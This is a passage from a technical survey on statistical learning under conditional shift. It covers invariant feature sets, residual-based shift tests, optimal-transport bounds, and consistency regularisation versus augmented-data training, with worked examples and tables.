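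Wu and colleagues also use the invariant components to repair feature matching. Their method, JointDIP, matches the joint distribution of the new representation and the invariant components, whereas ordinary matching uses only the representation. Suppose that both features are noisy measurements of the label, u = y + e₁ and v = ky + e₂, with independent noise. The covariance of u and v is then k times the variance of y, so a change in the sign of k can be detected without labels, and joint matching rejects v. They prove that JointDIP avoids label flipping in a model where the label generates the features, the classes are equally common, and the noise has the same distribution in every domain. For linear components, it is enough that their mean differs between classes.

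The running example violates the assumption about the noise. Given the label, u and v have covariance −k/2, which changes sign with k and exactly cancels the covariance they would otherwise share through y, so they are uncorrelated in every domain. Joint matching would therefore accept v. Real features may behave more like two measurements of one label or more like u and v, depending on how the data arise, and unlabelled data cannot always show which.

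When the assumptions hold, the gains can be large. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the target differs from the source only by a constant added to each of ten features. A classifier trained on one source domain is right 56% of the time in the target. Ordinary feature matching raises this to 88%, and training on target labels gives 89%.

In another of their simulations, the share of class 1 falls from 50% in the sources to 10% in the target, and some features are conditionally invariant. A classifier built on invariant components reaches 76% accuracy in the target. Reweighting it for the new class frequencies raises this to 90%, the same as always predicting the majority class. The reweighted classifier's source accuracy is only 50%, so it is probably doing little more than predicting the majority class.

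### A test with labelled target data

Conditional shift is much easier to detect with a few labelled target examples. One test is to compute the source model h's residual, y − h(x), on each of these examples and regress the residuals on the features. If h has learned the source's regression function and that function still holds in the target, the residuals average zero at every x, so all the coefficients should be near zero. A coefficient clearly different from zero is evidence of conditional shift and shows which feature is responsible.

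In the running example, the residual of u + v/2 has the expected value

(k/(k² + 1) − 1/2) v.

When k = −1, the slope on v is −1. Adding it to the source weight of 0.5 gives the correct target weight, −0.5. With n labels, the standard error of the slope is about 0.5/√n. For ten labels this is 0.16, so the estimate would typically lie about six standard errors from zero.

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the usual normal approximation gives

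n ≈ 8 × (risk of the target's best model) / (source model's excess risk over that model).

For a source with k = 1, this works out as 31/(k − 1)⁴.

| Target k | Slope of residual on v | Source model's excess risk over the target's best model | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | about 10 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0125 | about 500 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | about 30 |

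At k = −1 the formula gives 2 labels, too few to fit the regression and estimate the noise, so the table has a more realistic figure. Because the excess risk is in the denominator, shifts that add more risk take fewer labels to detect, and a shift that a few hundred labels fail to reveal cannot be adding much risk relative to the noise. The test needs more labels when there are more features. Testing ten coefficients jointly raises the factor of 8 to about 16, and the number of labels must always exceed the number of coefficients.

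Comparing the model's average error in the two domains does not show whether the relation to the label has changed. At k = 2, the relation between v and y has changed, yet the source model's risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because v now measures z more accurately. Error can also rise without any conditional shift if the target contains a larger share of inputs that were always hard to predict.

The residual test can also mislead when the source model is too simple, because covariate shift alone can then produce a trend in the residuals. Suppose y = x² in both domains, and the learner fits a straight line to a source where x is uniform between 0 and 1. That line has a slope of 1. In a target where x is uniform between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3, so the source line's residuals have a slope of 2. A more flexible source model reduces this problem, but it cannot guarantee correct predictions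 where the source has no data.

A linear regression of the residuals misses changes that are not linear in the features. It also misses changes in the label's variance alone, such as the one between k = 2 and k = 1/2. Such changes in variance would matter to anyone who needs accurate prediction intervals. The same target labels can also help to choose a model, which is a separate problem.

### Measuring the size of the shift

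The regression checks for a shift in particular directions. A measure of the whole shift should also work when source and target inputs barely overlap, but the obvious definition does not. Zhao and colleagues proved a version of the adaptation bound that replaces λ with the gap between the source and target labelling rules, averaged over whichever domain makes it smaller. This gap is zero under covariate shift.

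Chen and Xia object that the gap has no definite value if one domain contains inputs that the other lacks. In the counterexample with x between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target, the source data fit two source rules equally well. If the source rule assigns label 1 to every x above −1/2, the gap is 1/2. If it assigns label 1 only to x between −1/2 and 3/2, the gap is zero.

Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while minimising the average distance moved, and add a small entropy term to make the solution unique. The minimum distance is their measure of covariate shift. The solution also pairs source inputs with target inputs, mostly close ones, and their measure of conditional shift is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired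 inputs. Target error is then at most the source error plus a multiple of each measure, where the multiples depend on how fast the model and the loss can change. The bound covers regression and noisy labels as well as classification.

When k changes from 1 to −1 in the running example, with absolute error as the loss and a negligible entropy term, the covariate shift is zero and the conditional shift is the average size of v, about 1.13. The source model's absolute error is 0.56 in the source and 1.26 in the target, where the bound is 1.69.

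Estimating the conditional shift requires labels from both domains. The estimator pairs samples across the domains by optimal transport and averages the distance between their labels. Label noise biases the estimate upward, because two labels drawn from the same distribution still differ. Chen and Xia prove that the bias is at most the sum of the two domains' root-mean-square noise levels. In a simulation with a true shift of 1 and 10,000 samples per domain, the bias was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.49 when it was 1, and 1.45 when it was 2.

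This bias matters more when testing whether any shift exists. In the running example, when k changes from 1 to −1, the estimator would approach 1.38, not far above the true value of 1.13. But when k = 1 in both domains, it would approach 0.80, although the true shift is zero. An estimate therefore means little without a baseline, which one could get by applying the same estimator to two halves of the source data.

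Chen and Xia applied the method to a competition in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict the thermal stability of enzymes. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bound rose and fell with the test error across families, and conditional shift accounted for much of the bound. They think this shift is why the entrants' models failed to generalise. Some of the estimated shift may be label noise, but noise alone would not easily explain why the network did so much worse on some families than on others.

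They also applied the method to the learned representations of image classifiers. On coloured digits, the bound followed the target error closely during training, and two feature-matching methods had lower bounds and lower errors than ERM. On a harder task with photographs, paintings and sketches, the bound was much too high but still rose and fell with the error. For such models, the bound is probably more useful for comparing versions of a model than for predicting the size of the target error.

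## Defining the largest set of features that stays valid

A learner who knows how much the relation between the features and the label has changed still has to find out which features are safe to use. In the running example, the safe feature is u. A general definition has to distinguish u from every other feature or combination of features that a model might use.

Yang and colleagues look for the safe features as a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of some feature directions. A subspace is invariant if the label has the same conditional distribution in the source and the target given the features in it, and it is maximal if no larger invariant subspace contains it. Yang and colleagues assume that an "unknown but unique" maximal invariant subspace exists.

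Their formula conditions on x lying in the subspace, but it makes more sense to condition on the projection of x onto the subspace, which is the part of x that the subspace captures. In the running example, x lies on the u axis only if v = 0. Given u and v = 0, the variance of y is 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 2, so we would reject u if we took the formula literally. But the projection of x onto the u axis is u, which is invariant.

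In the linear model accompanying the definition, x is the sum of invariant and environmental parts in orthogonal directions. The label is a linear function of the invariant part plus noise z that is independent of that part. The invariant directions therefore form an invariant subspace, but not necessarily a maximal one. In one of the paper's examples, the environmental features are a vector of independent, mean-zero normal variables multiplied by the sign of z. Flipping the sign of such a vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so these features are independent of z in both domains. The distribution of the label given all the features is then the same in both domains, so the maximal invariant subspace is the whole feature space.

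### Why the set has to be maximal

Invariance alone is easy to achieve. The empty set is invariant whenever the label's distribution stays the same. This holds in the running example, where the resulting model always predicts 0 and has a risk of 2. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) give a small model in which both the empty set and the label's only cause are invariant. They therefore look for the invariant set with the lowest prediction error.

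Adding features to an invariant set never increases the risk of the best prediction, provided the larger set is also invariant. If an invariant set B contains an invariant set A, the best prediction from A is also a function of the features in B, so the best prediction from B has no higher risk in any domain. The best invariant set is therefore either maximal or tied with a maximal one.

However, a learner cannot find a maximal set by adding one safe feature at a time. Suppose y is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and both features have higher means in the target. The pair is invariant, but x₁ alone is not, because the missing x₂ has a higher mean in the target. x₂ alone and the empty set fail for the same reason. A search therefore has to judge whole sets, and d features have 2^d subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm solves the problem in general unless P = NP.

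### Variables, subspaces and representations

Most causal papers look for subsets of the measured variables. Pfister and colleagues require the expected label given the subset to be the same in every domain, whereas Kostin and colleagues require the label's whole distribution given the subset to be the same. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) also require only the expected label to match, because noise levels often differ between domains in practice.

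The choice of test can change which features are kept. Between k = 2 and k = 1/2, only the variance of y given u and v changes, so the pair passes the test on the mean but fails the test on the distribution. For squared loss, the test on the mean is enough in these two domains, and it allows a better model than u alone gives. But v passes only because the two values of k happen to give the same ratio k/(k² + 1). At k = 1 the ratio is different, so the weight on v would be wrong.

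A search over subsets can miss a stable quantity when the measured variables mix it with unstable ones. Suppose the dataset in the running example records p = u + v and q = v instead of u and v. If k takes the values 1 and −1, none of p, q and the pair is invariant, so the only invariant subset is the empty one, with a risk of 2. A search over subspaces can find the direction p − q, which equals u and gives a risk of 1.

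Images need an even more general definition, because no fixed set of pixels or fixed weighted sum of them shows the animal in every photograph. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) allow an invariant feature to be any function h(x), including a nonlinear one that a neural network learns. They choose the invariant feature with the highest mutual information with the label, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about y. The maximal invariant predictor is the prediction E[y|h(x)] based on that feature.

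They also give a condition under which an invariant feature h(x) leads to the lowest worst-case risk over a family of domains. Under this controllability condition, every domain in the family has a modified version, also in the family, in which h(x) contains all the information that x has about the label. For example, a photographer who has taken a picture of a dog on grass could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would give no information about the species.

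In the running example, the domain with k = 0 corresponds to the studio. No model has a risk below 1 there, and u has a risk of 1 in every domain, so u is optimal in the worst case if the family includes k = 0. If the family contains only k = 1 and k = 2, the condition fails and u is not optimal, because u + v/2 has risks of 0.5 and 0.25 in those domains.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the family contains only k = 1 and k = −1, v is informative in both domains. But the features have the same distribution in both, and the corrections for v cancel, so any model's average risk over the two domains is at least 1. The invariant predictor u is again optimal in the worst case.

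Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that the choice of family matters, whether the family is very narrow or very broad. If every photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is always informative and a model that ignores it is not optimal. If the family includes photographs taken in complete darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer an invariant feature, because a black picture contains no information about the label.

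### More than one maximal set

Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that maximising information gives the lowest worst-case risk under the additional assumption that every invariant feature is a function of one common invariant feature. Like the word "unique" in Yang and colleagues' definition, this assumption rules out a situation that can easily occur.

Let y, v₁ and v₂ be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let v₁ and v₂ each have a covariance of 0.5 with y, and let their covariance with each other, r, vary between domains. This could happen if two assessors score the same quantity y, working independently in some domains and conferring in others. Each assessor's accuracy stays the same across domains, but the correlation between their errors changes.

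The best weights b₁ and b₂ on the two scores satisfy b₁ + rb₂ = 0.5 and rb₁ + b₂ = 0.5, so both equal 0.5/(1 + r). They are 0.4 when r = 0.25, the value for independent errors, and 0.29 when r = 0.75. The pair of scores is therefore not invariant, but several smaller sets are.

| Features used | Best prediction of y | Risk | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₁ | 0.5v₁ | 0.75 | yes |
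| v₂ | 0.5v₂ | 0.75 | yes |
| v₁ − v₂ | 0 | 1 | yes |
| v₁ and v₂ | 0.5(v₁ + v₂)/(1 + r) | 1 − 0.5/(1 + r) | no |

Any other direction av₁ + bv₂ has a variance that depends on r and a fixed, nonzero covariance with y, so its best weight changes with r. Exactly three lines in the plane of features are therefore invariant. Each is maximal, because the only larger subspace is the whole plane, which is not invariant. There is thus no unique maximal invariant subspace, and one of the three lines, v₁ − v₂, is independent of the label and predicts no better than the empty set. A maximal subspace leaves out nothing that could safely be added to it, but it does not guarantee a useful model.

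Maximising information excludes v₁ − v₂ but leaves the scores v₁ and v₂ tied. The common feature assumed by Koyama and Yamaguchi cannot exist, because it would have to determine both scores, and predictions that use both together are not stable.

The subsets v₁ and v₂ also show why the maximal invariant set is not always unique. If the union of two invariant sets were always invariant, the union of all invariant sets would be the only maximal one. But Pfister and colleagues note that the union of two stable sets need not be stable.

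Their method averages predictions from all the sets that appear invariant and predictive, mainly because a finite sample leaves doubt about which sets qualify. In the example with two assessors, averaging improves on using a single maximal set even with unlimited data. The average of 0.5v₁ and 0.5v₂ has a risk of 0.625 + r/8, which is below the 0.75 risk of either predictor alone for every r below 1. The averaged model uses v₁ + v₂, which is not an invariant direction, so its risk varies between domains. But for squared loss the risk of an average never exceeds the average of the risks, so the averaged model's risk is never above 0.75.

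### The stable blanket

Uniqueness does hold for subsets of variables if the learner knows enough about the causes. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes and some noise produce it. Assume that the label's own mechanism is the same in both domains, and that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. Kostin and colleagues state that the graph and the list of shifted mechanisms then determine one best invariant set:

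all features, except those that the label directly affects and whose mechanisms have shifted, and except everything downstream of these.

Predicting the label from one of its effects means reasoning backwards through the mechanism that produced the effect, so the predictions become unreliable if that mechanism has changed. A change in the mechanism that produces a cause of the label does not cause this problem, because the model receives the cause's new value as input and the label still depends on it in the same way.

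Pfister and colleagues introduced the stable blanket, the smallest part of this set that makes the rest redundant. It consists of the label's direct causes, the effects that remain after the exclusion, and the other direct causes of those effects. Kostin and colleagues use the same name for the full set, which gives the same predictions. If no mechanism shifts, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes all other features redundant within a single domain. If every mechanism except the label's shifts, the stable blanket contains only the label's direct causes.

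Pfister and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the weights pooled least squares gives to features outside the stable blanket go to zero as the shifts between sources grow without limit. In one of their examples, y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is y plus noise plus an offset that differs between domains, with all noise variances equal to 1. If the offset has variance V across the sources, pooled training gives x₁ a weight of (1 + V)/(2 + V) and x₂ a weight of 1/(2 + V). With V = 8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Because x₂ keeps some weight at any finite V, a target whose offset is much larger than any in the sources can still cause large errors.

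Hidden confounding can destroy uniqueness even when the learner knows the whole graph. Let y, h and w be independent standard normal variables, and let the learner observe a = y + h and b = kh + w, where k varies. Here a is a reading of y with error h, and b is an imperfect gauge of that error. The best prediction from a alone is a/2 in every domain, and b alone is independent of y in every domain. From both together it is

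((k² + 1)a − kb)/(k² + 2),

which depends on k. So {a} and {b} are both maximal, although {b} is useless. If the learner could also observe h, the confounding would disappear and all three features together would be invariant, because y is exactly a − h.

When a problem contains several such groups of features, the number of choices multiplies. Kostin and colleagues cite a result that d features can have 2^(d/4) maximal invariant sets, which is 1,024 for 40 features. Confounding does not always produce more than one maximal set. In the running example, z is a hidden confounder of y and v, but {u} is the only maximal set when k takes the values 1 and −1.

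### What the source data can identify

In practice, the learner rarely knows the graph or the list of shifts and has to infer the invariant set from data. With a single source domain, every set of features is trivially invariant because there is no other domain to compare. One domain can be enough only under strong assumptions about the form of the relation. For example, Gu and colleagues (2024) note that it can be enough if the learner knows that the invariant relation is linear and can check the residuals for nonlinear patterns. This check would not help in the running example, where all variables are normal and every regression is linear.

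With several labelled sources, the learner can use invariant causal prediction (Peters et al.), which tests each subset of features for invariance and returns the intersection of those that pass. If the label's mechanism is the same in every source and there is no hidden confounding, the set of the label's direct causes is invariant. The intersection then contains only direct causes unless the test wrongly rejects this set, and the method controls the probability of this error.

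However, the intersection is often empty. It is always empty if the label has the same distribution in every source, because the empty set then passes the test. This happens in the running example for any k. The method would return {u} if k varied and the mean of u also differed between sources, since every set without u would then fail. In the example with two assessors, {v₁} and {v₂} both pass, so the intersection is empty. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the method often finds few or no causes, because the sources are too similar or because of confounding.

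For prediction, the learner needs the opposite guarantee, that the chosen set contains no unstable feature. Gu and colleagues (2025) give a condition on the sources that ensures this for linear models. Every set that contains an endogenously spurious feature, one that biases pooled training because it is correlated with z, must give different least-squares coefficients in at least two sources. Any set that gives the same coefficients in every source then contains no such feature. Features that are uncorrelated with z in the pooled data cannot improve on the invariant predictor, so it has the lowest pooled risk among models whose coefficients are the same in every source.

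In the running example, sources with k = 1 and k = 0.5 satisfy the condition, because the best weight on v is 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Sources with k = 2 and k = 0.5 violate it, because the best weight is 0.4 in both. The condition also fails in the example with two assessors, because if v₁ is the invariant set, v₂ is a biasing feature, yet v₂ alone gives the same fit everywhere.

The condition allows the invariant set to include an effect of the label, not just causes, if the effect's mechanism is the same in all sources. The 2024 paper proves that a set satisfying a general version of the condition exists for any nondegenerate interventions on the features, and calls its members pragmatic direct causes. They are the true direct causes only if the sources vary enough.

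Two sources can be enough when searching over subsets of variables, but a search over subspaces or representations can fail in many more ways. With sources at k = 1 and k = 0.5 again, the single feature u + v has covariance with y of 2 in the first source and 1.5 in the second, and variance of 3 and 2.25, so its best weight is 2/3 in both. It passes a test on the mean, and its risks in the two sources are 0.67 and 1, no higher than those of u. With the same weight at k = −1, its risk is 3.33, worse than that of the source model u + v/2. A third source with k = 2 would reveal the problem, because the best weight there is 0.5. A test on the whole distribution would also reveal it, since the risks in the two sources differ. According to the 2024 paper, invariant risk minimisation, which searches over representations, needs at least as many source domains as there are features, even for linear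 models.

### From the sources to the target

All these conditions concern the source domains. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) states that every feature that is invariant across all possible domains is also invariant across the source domains, but the reverse need not hold.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with signed photographs of cats and dogs against different backgrounds. In one training set, 90% of the animals in water are cats, and so are 90% of the animals in pictures signed by Irma. In the other, 90% of the animals in water are still cats, but only 10% of those in Irma's pictures are. Comparing the two sets shows that the signature is an unreliable predictor, but the background still seems stable. Yet each set is a mixture of two groups of pictures, and in the smaller group all the animals in water are dogs. If the pictures were labelled by group,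 the learner could rule out the background too. Existing domain labels can therefore be too coarse, so Liu and colleagues propose a method that looks for finer groups within the data.

A simplified example from Kostin and colleagues shows that neither the largest nor the smallest invariant set is safe. Let y be x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and let x₃ be y plus noise, where x₁, x₂ and both noise terms have variance 1. Two sources differ only in the mean of x₁, so every set that contains x₁ is invariant across them. In the target, the means of x₁ and x₂ are both higher by t than in one of the sources, and x₃ is y + t plus noise.

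The largest source-invariant set contains all three features, and its risk rises from 0.5 in the sources to 0.5 + t²/4 in the target. The intersection is {x₁}, and its risk, for a model fitted to that same source, rises from 2 to 2 + t². Only the risk of {x₁, x₂} stays the same, at 1. At t = 3, the target risks of these three sets are 2.75, 11 and 1, respectively. The true invariant set must be among the four that pass the test if the label's mechanism never changes, but it cannot be identified from source data alone, however much is available.

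More varied sources shorten the list of candidates, but they can also rule out useful features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the invariant subspace shrinks as it has to hold across more domains, and may lose predictive information that only some of them share. In the running example, adding a source with k = −1 to several with k near 1 correctly excludes v from the set that is valid everywhere. But if the target has k = 1, the model without v has a risk of 1, twice that of the best model.

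## Enforcing invariance with augmented data

Source data alone may not identify the invariant features, but people often know something about them in advance. For example, anyone who labels photographs of cows and camels knows that recolouring the sand behind a camel does not change the correct label. Data augmentation uses such knowledge by adding altered copies of each sample to the training set, each with the same label as the original. In the running example, a copy of (u, v) might be (u, 2v), with y unchanged.

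If v is a separate column in the dataset, deleting it is simpler and works just as well. Augmented copies are useful when the unstable feature is easy to alter but hard to isolate. For example, a program can change the background of a photograph, but the background's pixels vary from picture to picture, so it can't be deleted like a column.

### Two ways to use the same copies

Augmented-data ERM treats the copies as extra labelled samples and minimises the average loss on originals and copies together. Consistency regularisation compares predictions with labels only on the originals, and adds a penalty when the model's output on a copy differs from its output on the original. With one copy xᵢ′ per sample, it minimises

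Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + μ Σ (h(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ′))²,

where μ is the strength of the penalty. As μ grows without limit, the penalty becomes a constraint that the two outputs must be equal. In a neural network, the second sum can compare internal representations instead of outputs. It contains no labels, so it can also include unlabelled samples.

Adding augmented copies changes the distribution of the training data. *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding* (2025) points out that minimising the risk on the augmented distribution does not necessarily minimise it on the original one. This is a drawback in ordinary learning, but it may be an advantage under a conditional shift, where the model with the lowest source risk fails in the target domain.

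Yang and colleagues compare the two methods on the same labelled samples and augmented copies. Most of their paper assumes that training and test data come from one distribution, but an appendix extends the comparison to domain adaptation.

### The saving in variance

Their Theorem 1 concerns linear regression without any domain shift. The label is a linear function of d features plus independent noise of variance s², and the alterations do not change the value of that function. Let d_aug be the number of independent directions in which the copies differ from their originals. The expected excess risk over the true function, averaged over the N originals and all their copies, is exactly

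- (d − d_aug)s²/N under the consistency constraint
- (d − d_aug + d′)s²/N for augmented-data ERM

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug.

The proof for the constraint starts from the expected excess risk of least squares with p free weights, which is ps²/N at the points in the sample. A linear model gives the same output on a sample and its copy only if it has zero weight along the difference between them, so the constraint removes one free weight for each altered direction. Because the outputs on the copies then equal those on the originals, the copies add no further error.

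Augmented-data ERM keeps all d weights. It has more rows, but each copy repeats the label noise of its original, so the extra rows add no new information about the labels. The weights in the altered directions can still fit some of this noise, and d′ measures how much.

The paper's example has 50 samples, noise of variance 1 and 30 features, only five of which affect the label. The copies double some of the other features and flip the sign of the rest. If the copies alter all 25 irrelevant features, the constraint gives an excess risk of 5/50, or 0.1. With augmented-data ERM, doubling all 25 gives an excess risk of about 0.54, because each doubled feature adds about 0.9 to d′. Flipping all 25 gives 0.1, the same as the constraint. A flipped feature adds nothing to d′, because its product with the noise in the original cancels its product with the same noise in the copy.

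Yang and colleagues also extend the analysis to neural networks. A few copies are enough to make a linear model ignore a direction everywhere, but a network could give the same output for each training sample and its copies and still depend on that direction elsewhere. They prove that this is unlikely for a network with one hidden layer if the hidden layer's outputs are the same for each sample and its copies, the alterations are random, and there are at least four times as many copies as altered directions. The error bound is then proportional to √((d − d_aug)/N). If the copies alter all but one direction and each sample has one copy, their bound is proportional to √(1/N) for consistency regularisation and √(d/N) for augmented-data ERM. Comparing these bounds gives weaker evidence than the exact formulas for linear regression.

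### Copies that change the correct label

Real alterations are seldom perfectly harmless. A strong crop can remove the animal, and a change of colour can make one species look like another. The constraint would then force the model to ignore something that matters, so Yang and colleagues use a finite penalty instead. At the best value of μ, their Theorem 2 bounds the excess risk by

(d − d_aug)s²/N + B √(s²T/N).

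B is the root-mean-square change that the alterations make to the correct output, and T is large when the alterations are small compared with the natural variation of the features. Both terms vanish as N grows. The paper's lower bound for augmented-data ERM includes a bias independent of N, because the method learns wrong labels for the copies however many samples it has.

A second simulation has 30 features, ten of which have a true weight of 1 or −1, and label noise of variance 0.01. The augmented copies add noise of variance 0.1 to the last 24 features, four of which affect the label. With one copy per sample, the average variance of an altered feature rises from 1 to 1.05, while its covariance with the label stays the same. Augmented-data ERM therefore shrinks the feature's weight towards 1/1.05 of its true value. Shrinking the weights of the four features that affect the label leaves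 an excess risk of about 0.009 even with unlimited data, more than the 0.006 that plain least squares would have with the simulation's 50 samples. Consistency regularisation with a well-chosen penalty does better than augmented-data ERM here.

However, the value of μ that gives the bound is proportional to 1/√N. As N grows, the penalty shrinks and the method approaches plain ERM on the original samples, which is also unbiased in this setting. The large-sample advantage in Theorem 2 is therefore over training on wrongly labelled copies, and a learner could also get it by discarding the copies.

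### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the same network on 10,000 labelled images, with seven copies of each. They made each copy by applying two randomly chosen transformations, such as rotations and changes of contrast. They averaged the test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Test accuracy |
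|---|---|
| Original images only (μ = 0) | 62.8% |
| Augmented-data ERM | 69.4% |
| Consistency penalty, μ = 1 | 68.6% |
| Consistency penalty, μ = 5 | 70.6% |
| Consistency penalty, μ = 10 | 70.5% |
| Consistency penalty, μ = 20 | 68.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the augmented copies. The penalty adds about one percentage point of accuracy if its strength, μ, is right, and slightly reduces accuracy if it is too weak or too strong. Choosing μ by test accuracy would slightly overstate the method's performance, but the results at 5 and 10 are almost the same, so the advantage does not depend on one exact value.

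With only one copy per image, the advantage grew to 2.1 points, in line with the theory that consistency regularisation needs fewer copies. Stronger alterations reduced the advantage, and when each copy went through ten transformations in a row, the penalty gave 69.0% accuracy, below the 69.7% from augmented-data ERM. Yang and colleagues think the penalty was then enforcing agreement between images whose correct labels differed. When they added the penalty on labelled images to FixMatch, a method that trains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled images, accuracy rose by more than three points.

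The training and test images come from the same distribution, so the experiment does not directly test conditional shift. The paper relies on theory for that.

### The model with two domains

The appendix on domain adaptation uses the linear model from the previous section, with d_iv invariant and d_e environmental directions. The label is b\*′x + z, where z is normal noise with variance s², independent of the invariant features. The environmental features may depend on the invariant features, the label and the domain. The running example has this form, with d_iv = d_e = 1.

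The theorems also assume that the source features have bounded variances and no extreme tails. In the target, the variances of the invariant features must lie between fixed limits, and every environmental direction must have a variance of at least c_te. Theorem 10, on augmented-data ERM, also requires the target's environmental features to be uncorrelated with z, as v is at k = 0. This makes the invariant predictor the best linear model for the target.

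The strongest assumption is that the augmented copies leave the invariant part of x unchanged and alter the environmental part in all d_e of its directions. According to the appendix, the invariant subspace is unknown, but whoever makes the copies must know enough about it to leave that part of x unchanged. The analysis there also requires the subspace to be unique, which need not hold.

### The error under the consistency constraint

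Theorem 9 bounds the constrained model's expected target excess risk over the invariant predictor by a term of order s²d_iv/N. This bound does not depend on the number of environmental features or their variance in the target.

The proof first shows that the constraint removes all environmental directions. Each copy differs from its original only in those directions, and by assumption the differences span them. A weight vector that gives equal outputs on every pair is orthogonal to all the differences, so it has no environmental component. The problem then reduces to ordinary least squares on the invariant features.

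Since z is independent of those features, the errors in their weights have mean zero, and the covariance matrix of these errors is s²/N times the expected inverse of the features' sample covariance matrix. The excess risk scales these errors by the covariance matrix of the invariant features in the target. The assumptions bound both the expected inverse and the target covariance matrix, so each of the d_iv weights contributes on the order of s²/N to the excess risk.

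In the running example, a single copy (u, 2v) with nonzero v forces the weight b on v to be zero, because the outputs on the sample and its copy differ by bv. The learner then fits y to u alone, and its expected excess risk over the invariant predictor u is 1/(N − 2), or about 0.01 for 100 samples. This is true for every target k, because Theorem 9 does not need the environmental features to be uncorrelated with z. At k = −1 the model is still 0.5 worse than the best linear model for the target, which the theorem allows because its benchmark is the invariant predictor.

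### The extra error of augmented-data ERM

According to Theorem 10, the expected target excess risk of augmented-data ERM is at least that of the constrained model plus

c_te × EER_e.

EER_e is half the expected squared length of the weights that augmented-data ERM would give to the environmental features if it fitted z using only those features. The half comes from the paper's halved loss. Yang and colleagues state that EER_e is always positive. If the environmental features vary greatly in the target domain, c_te is very large and the loss can be very large too.

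The proof starts from the fact that b\* gives the same output on an original and its copies, so it fits both equally well. Any error in the fitted weights therefore comes from z, which appears in the original's label and again in each copy's. Because z is uncorrelated with every feature in the target, the excess risk is the squared error in the weights, weighted by the target's covariance matrix. The paper then splits this risk into an invariant and an environmental part. It bounds the invariant part from below by the whole excess risk of the constrained model, and the environmental part by c_te × EER_e.

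Example 3 in the appendix estimates the gap. The environmental features are sign(z)e, where e is a vector of independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1 in the source and σ_t² in the target. To fit these features, least squares computes the sum of sign(zᵢ)eᵢzᵢ over the samples, which equals the sum of |zᵢ|eᵢ. Since e is independent of z, this sum has mean zero and variance Ns² for each feature. Dividing by the feature's sum of squares, about N, gives a weight with variance s²/N. The vector of d_e weights has an expected squared length of order s²d_e/N, and the target risk multiplies this by at least c_te.

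### Variance in the paper's example, bias in the running example

The gap in Example 3 is real, but it comes entirely from estimation error, not from a conditional shift. As explained earlier, the example's environmental features are independent of z in both domains, so even plain ERM converges to b\*′x.

For instance, suppose there is one environmental feature, s² = 1, the target variance is 100, and the augmented copies double the feature. ERM on the augmented data then gives the feature a weight with mean zero and variance 0.36/N, which adds 36/N to the target risk. The added risk is 0.36 for 100 samples and 0.0036 for 10,000.

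In the running example, however, with a source at k = 1, the covariance of v and z is 1 and the variance of v is 2, so plain ERM gives v a weight of 0.5. With one copy (u, 2v) per sample, the covariance averages (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 over originals and copies, and the mean square averages (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Augmented-data ERM therefore gives v a weight of 0.3, and the consistency constraint gives it zero. In a target with k = 0, where v has variance 1 and carries no information, the excess risk over u is 0.25 for plain ERM, 0.09 for augmented-data ERM and 0 with the consistency constraint. These values assume an infinite source sample, so more source data cannot reduce them.

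Theorem 10 also covers this case, because EER_e includes both the bias and the variance of the environmental weights. Its general conclusion about conditional shift therefore holds in large samples whenever the copies leave some of the bias in place. Example 3 happens to have no bias to remove.

The remaining bias depends on how the copies alter v. The next table shows the results of augmented-data ERM with an infinite source sample, k = 1 and one copy per example. A negative excess risk means the model does better than u.

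| Value of v in the copy | Weight on v | Excess risk over u, target k = 0 | Target k = −1 | Target k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no copies | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| v/2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.92 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2v | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.78 | −0.42 |
| v from another random sample | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| −v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding copies with v halved makes the model rely on v more than it would under plain ERM. Because v is smaller in these copies, it needs a larger weight to predict the same part of the label. Setting v to zero in the copies doesn't change its weight, because those rows contain no information about v. Fading or blanking out the background in half of the training pictures may therefore not reduce a model's reliance on it. The consistency constraint gives v zero weight for every alteration in the table.

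Extra copies do not always help either. With many copies that double v, the weight approaches 0.25, the right weight for predicting z from 2v in the source. The weight does fall toward zero when the copies take their values of v from other samples. It is then 0.5/(m + 1) with m copies per sample, or about 0.06 with seven.

The last column shows that if the target has k = 1, as the source does, the constrained model loses all of the improvement that v offers, while augmented-data ERM with doubled copies keeps most of it. Theorem 10 excludes this case by assuming that v is uncorrelated with z in the target.

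### Two exceptions to Theorem 10

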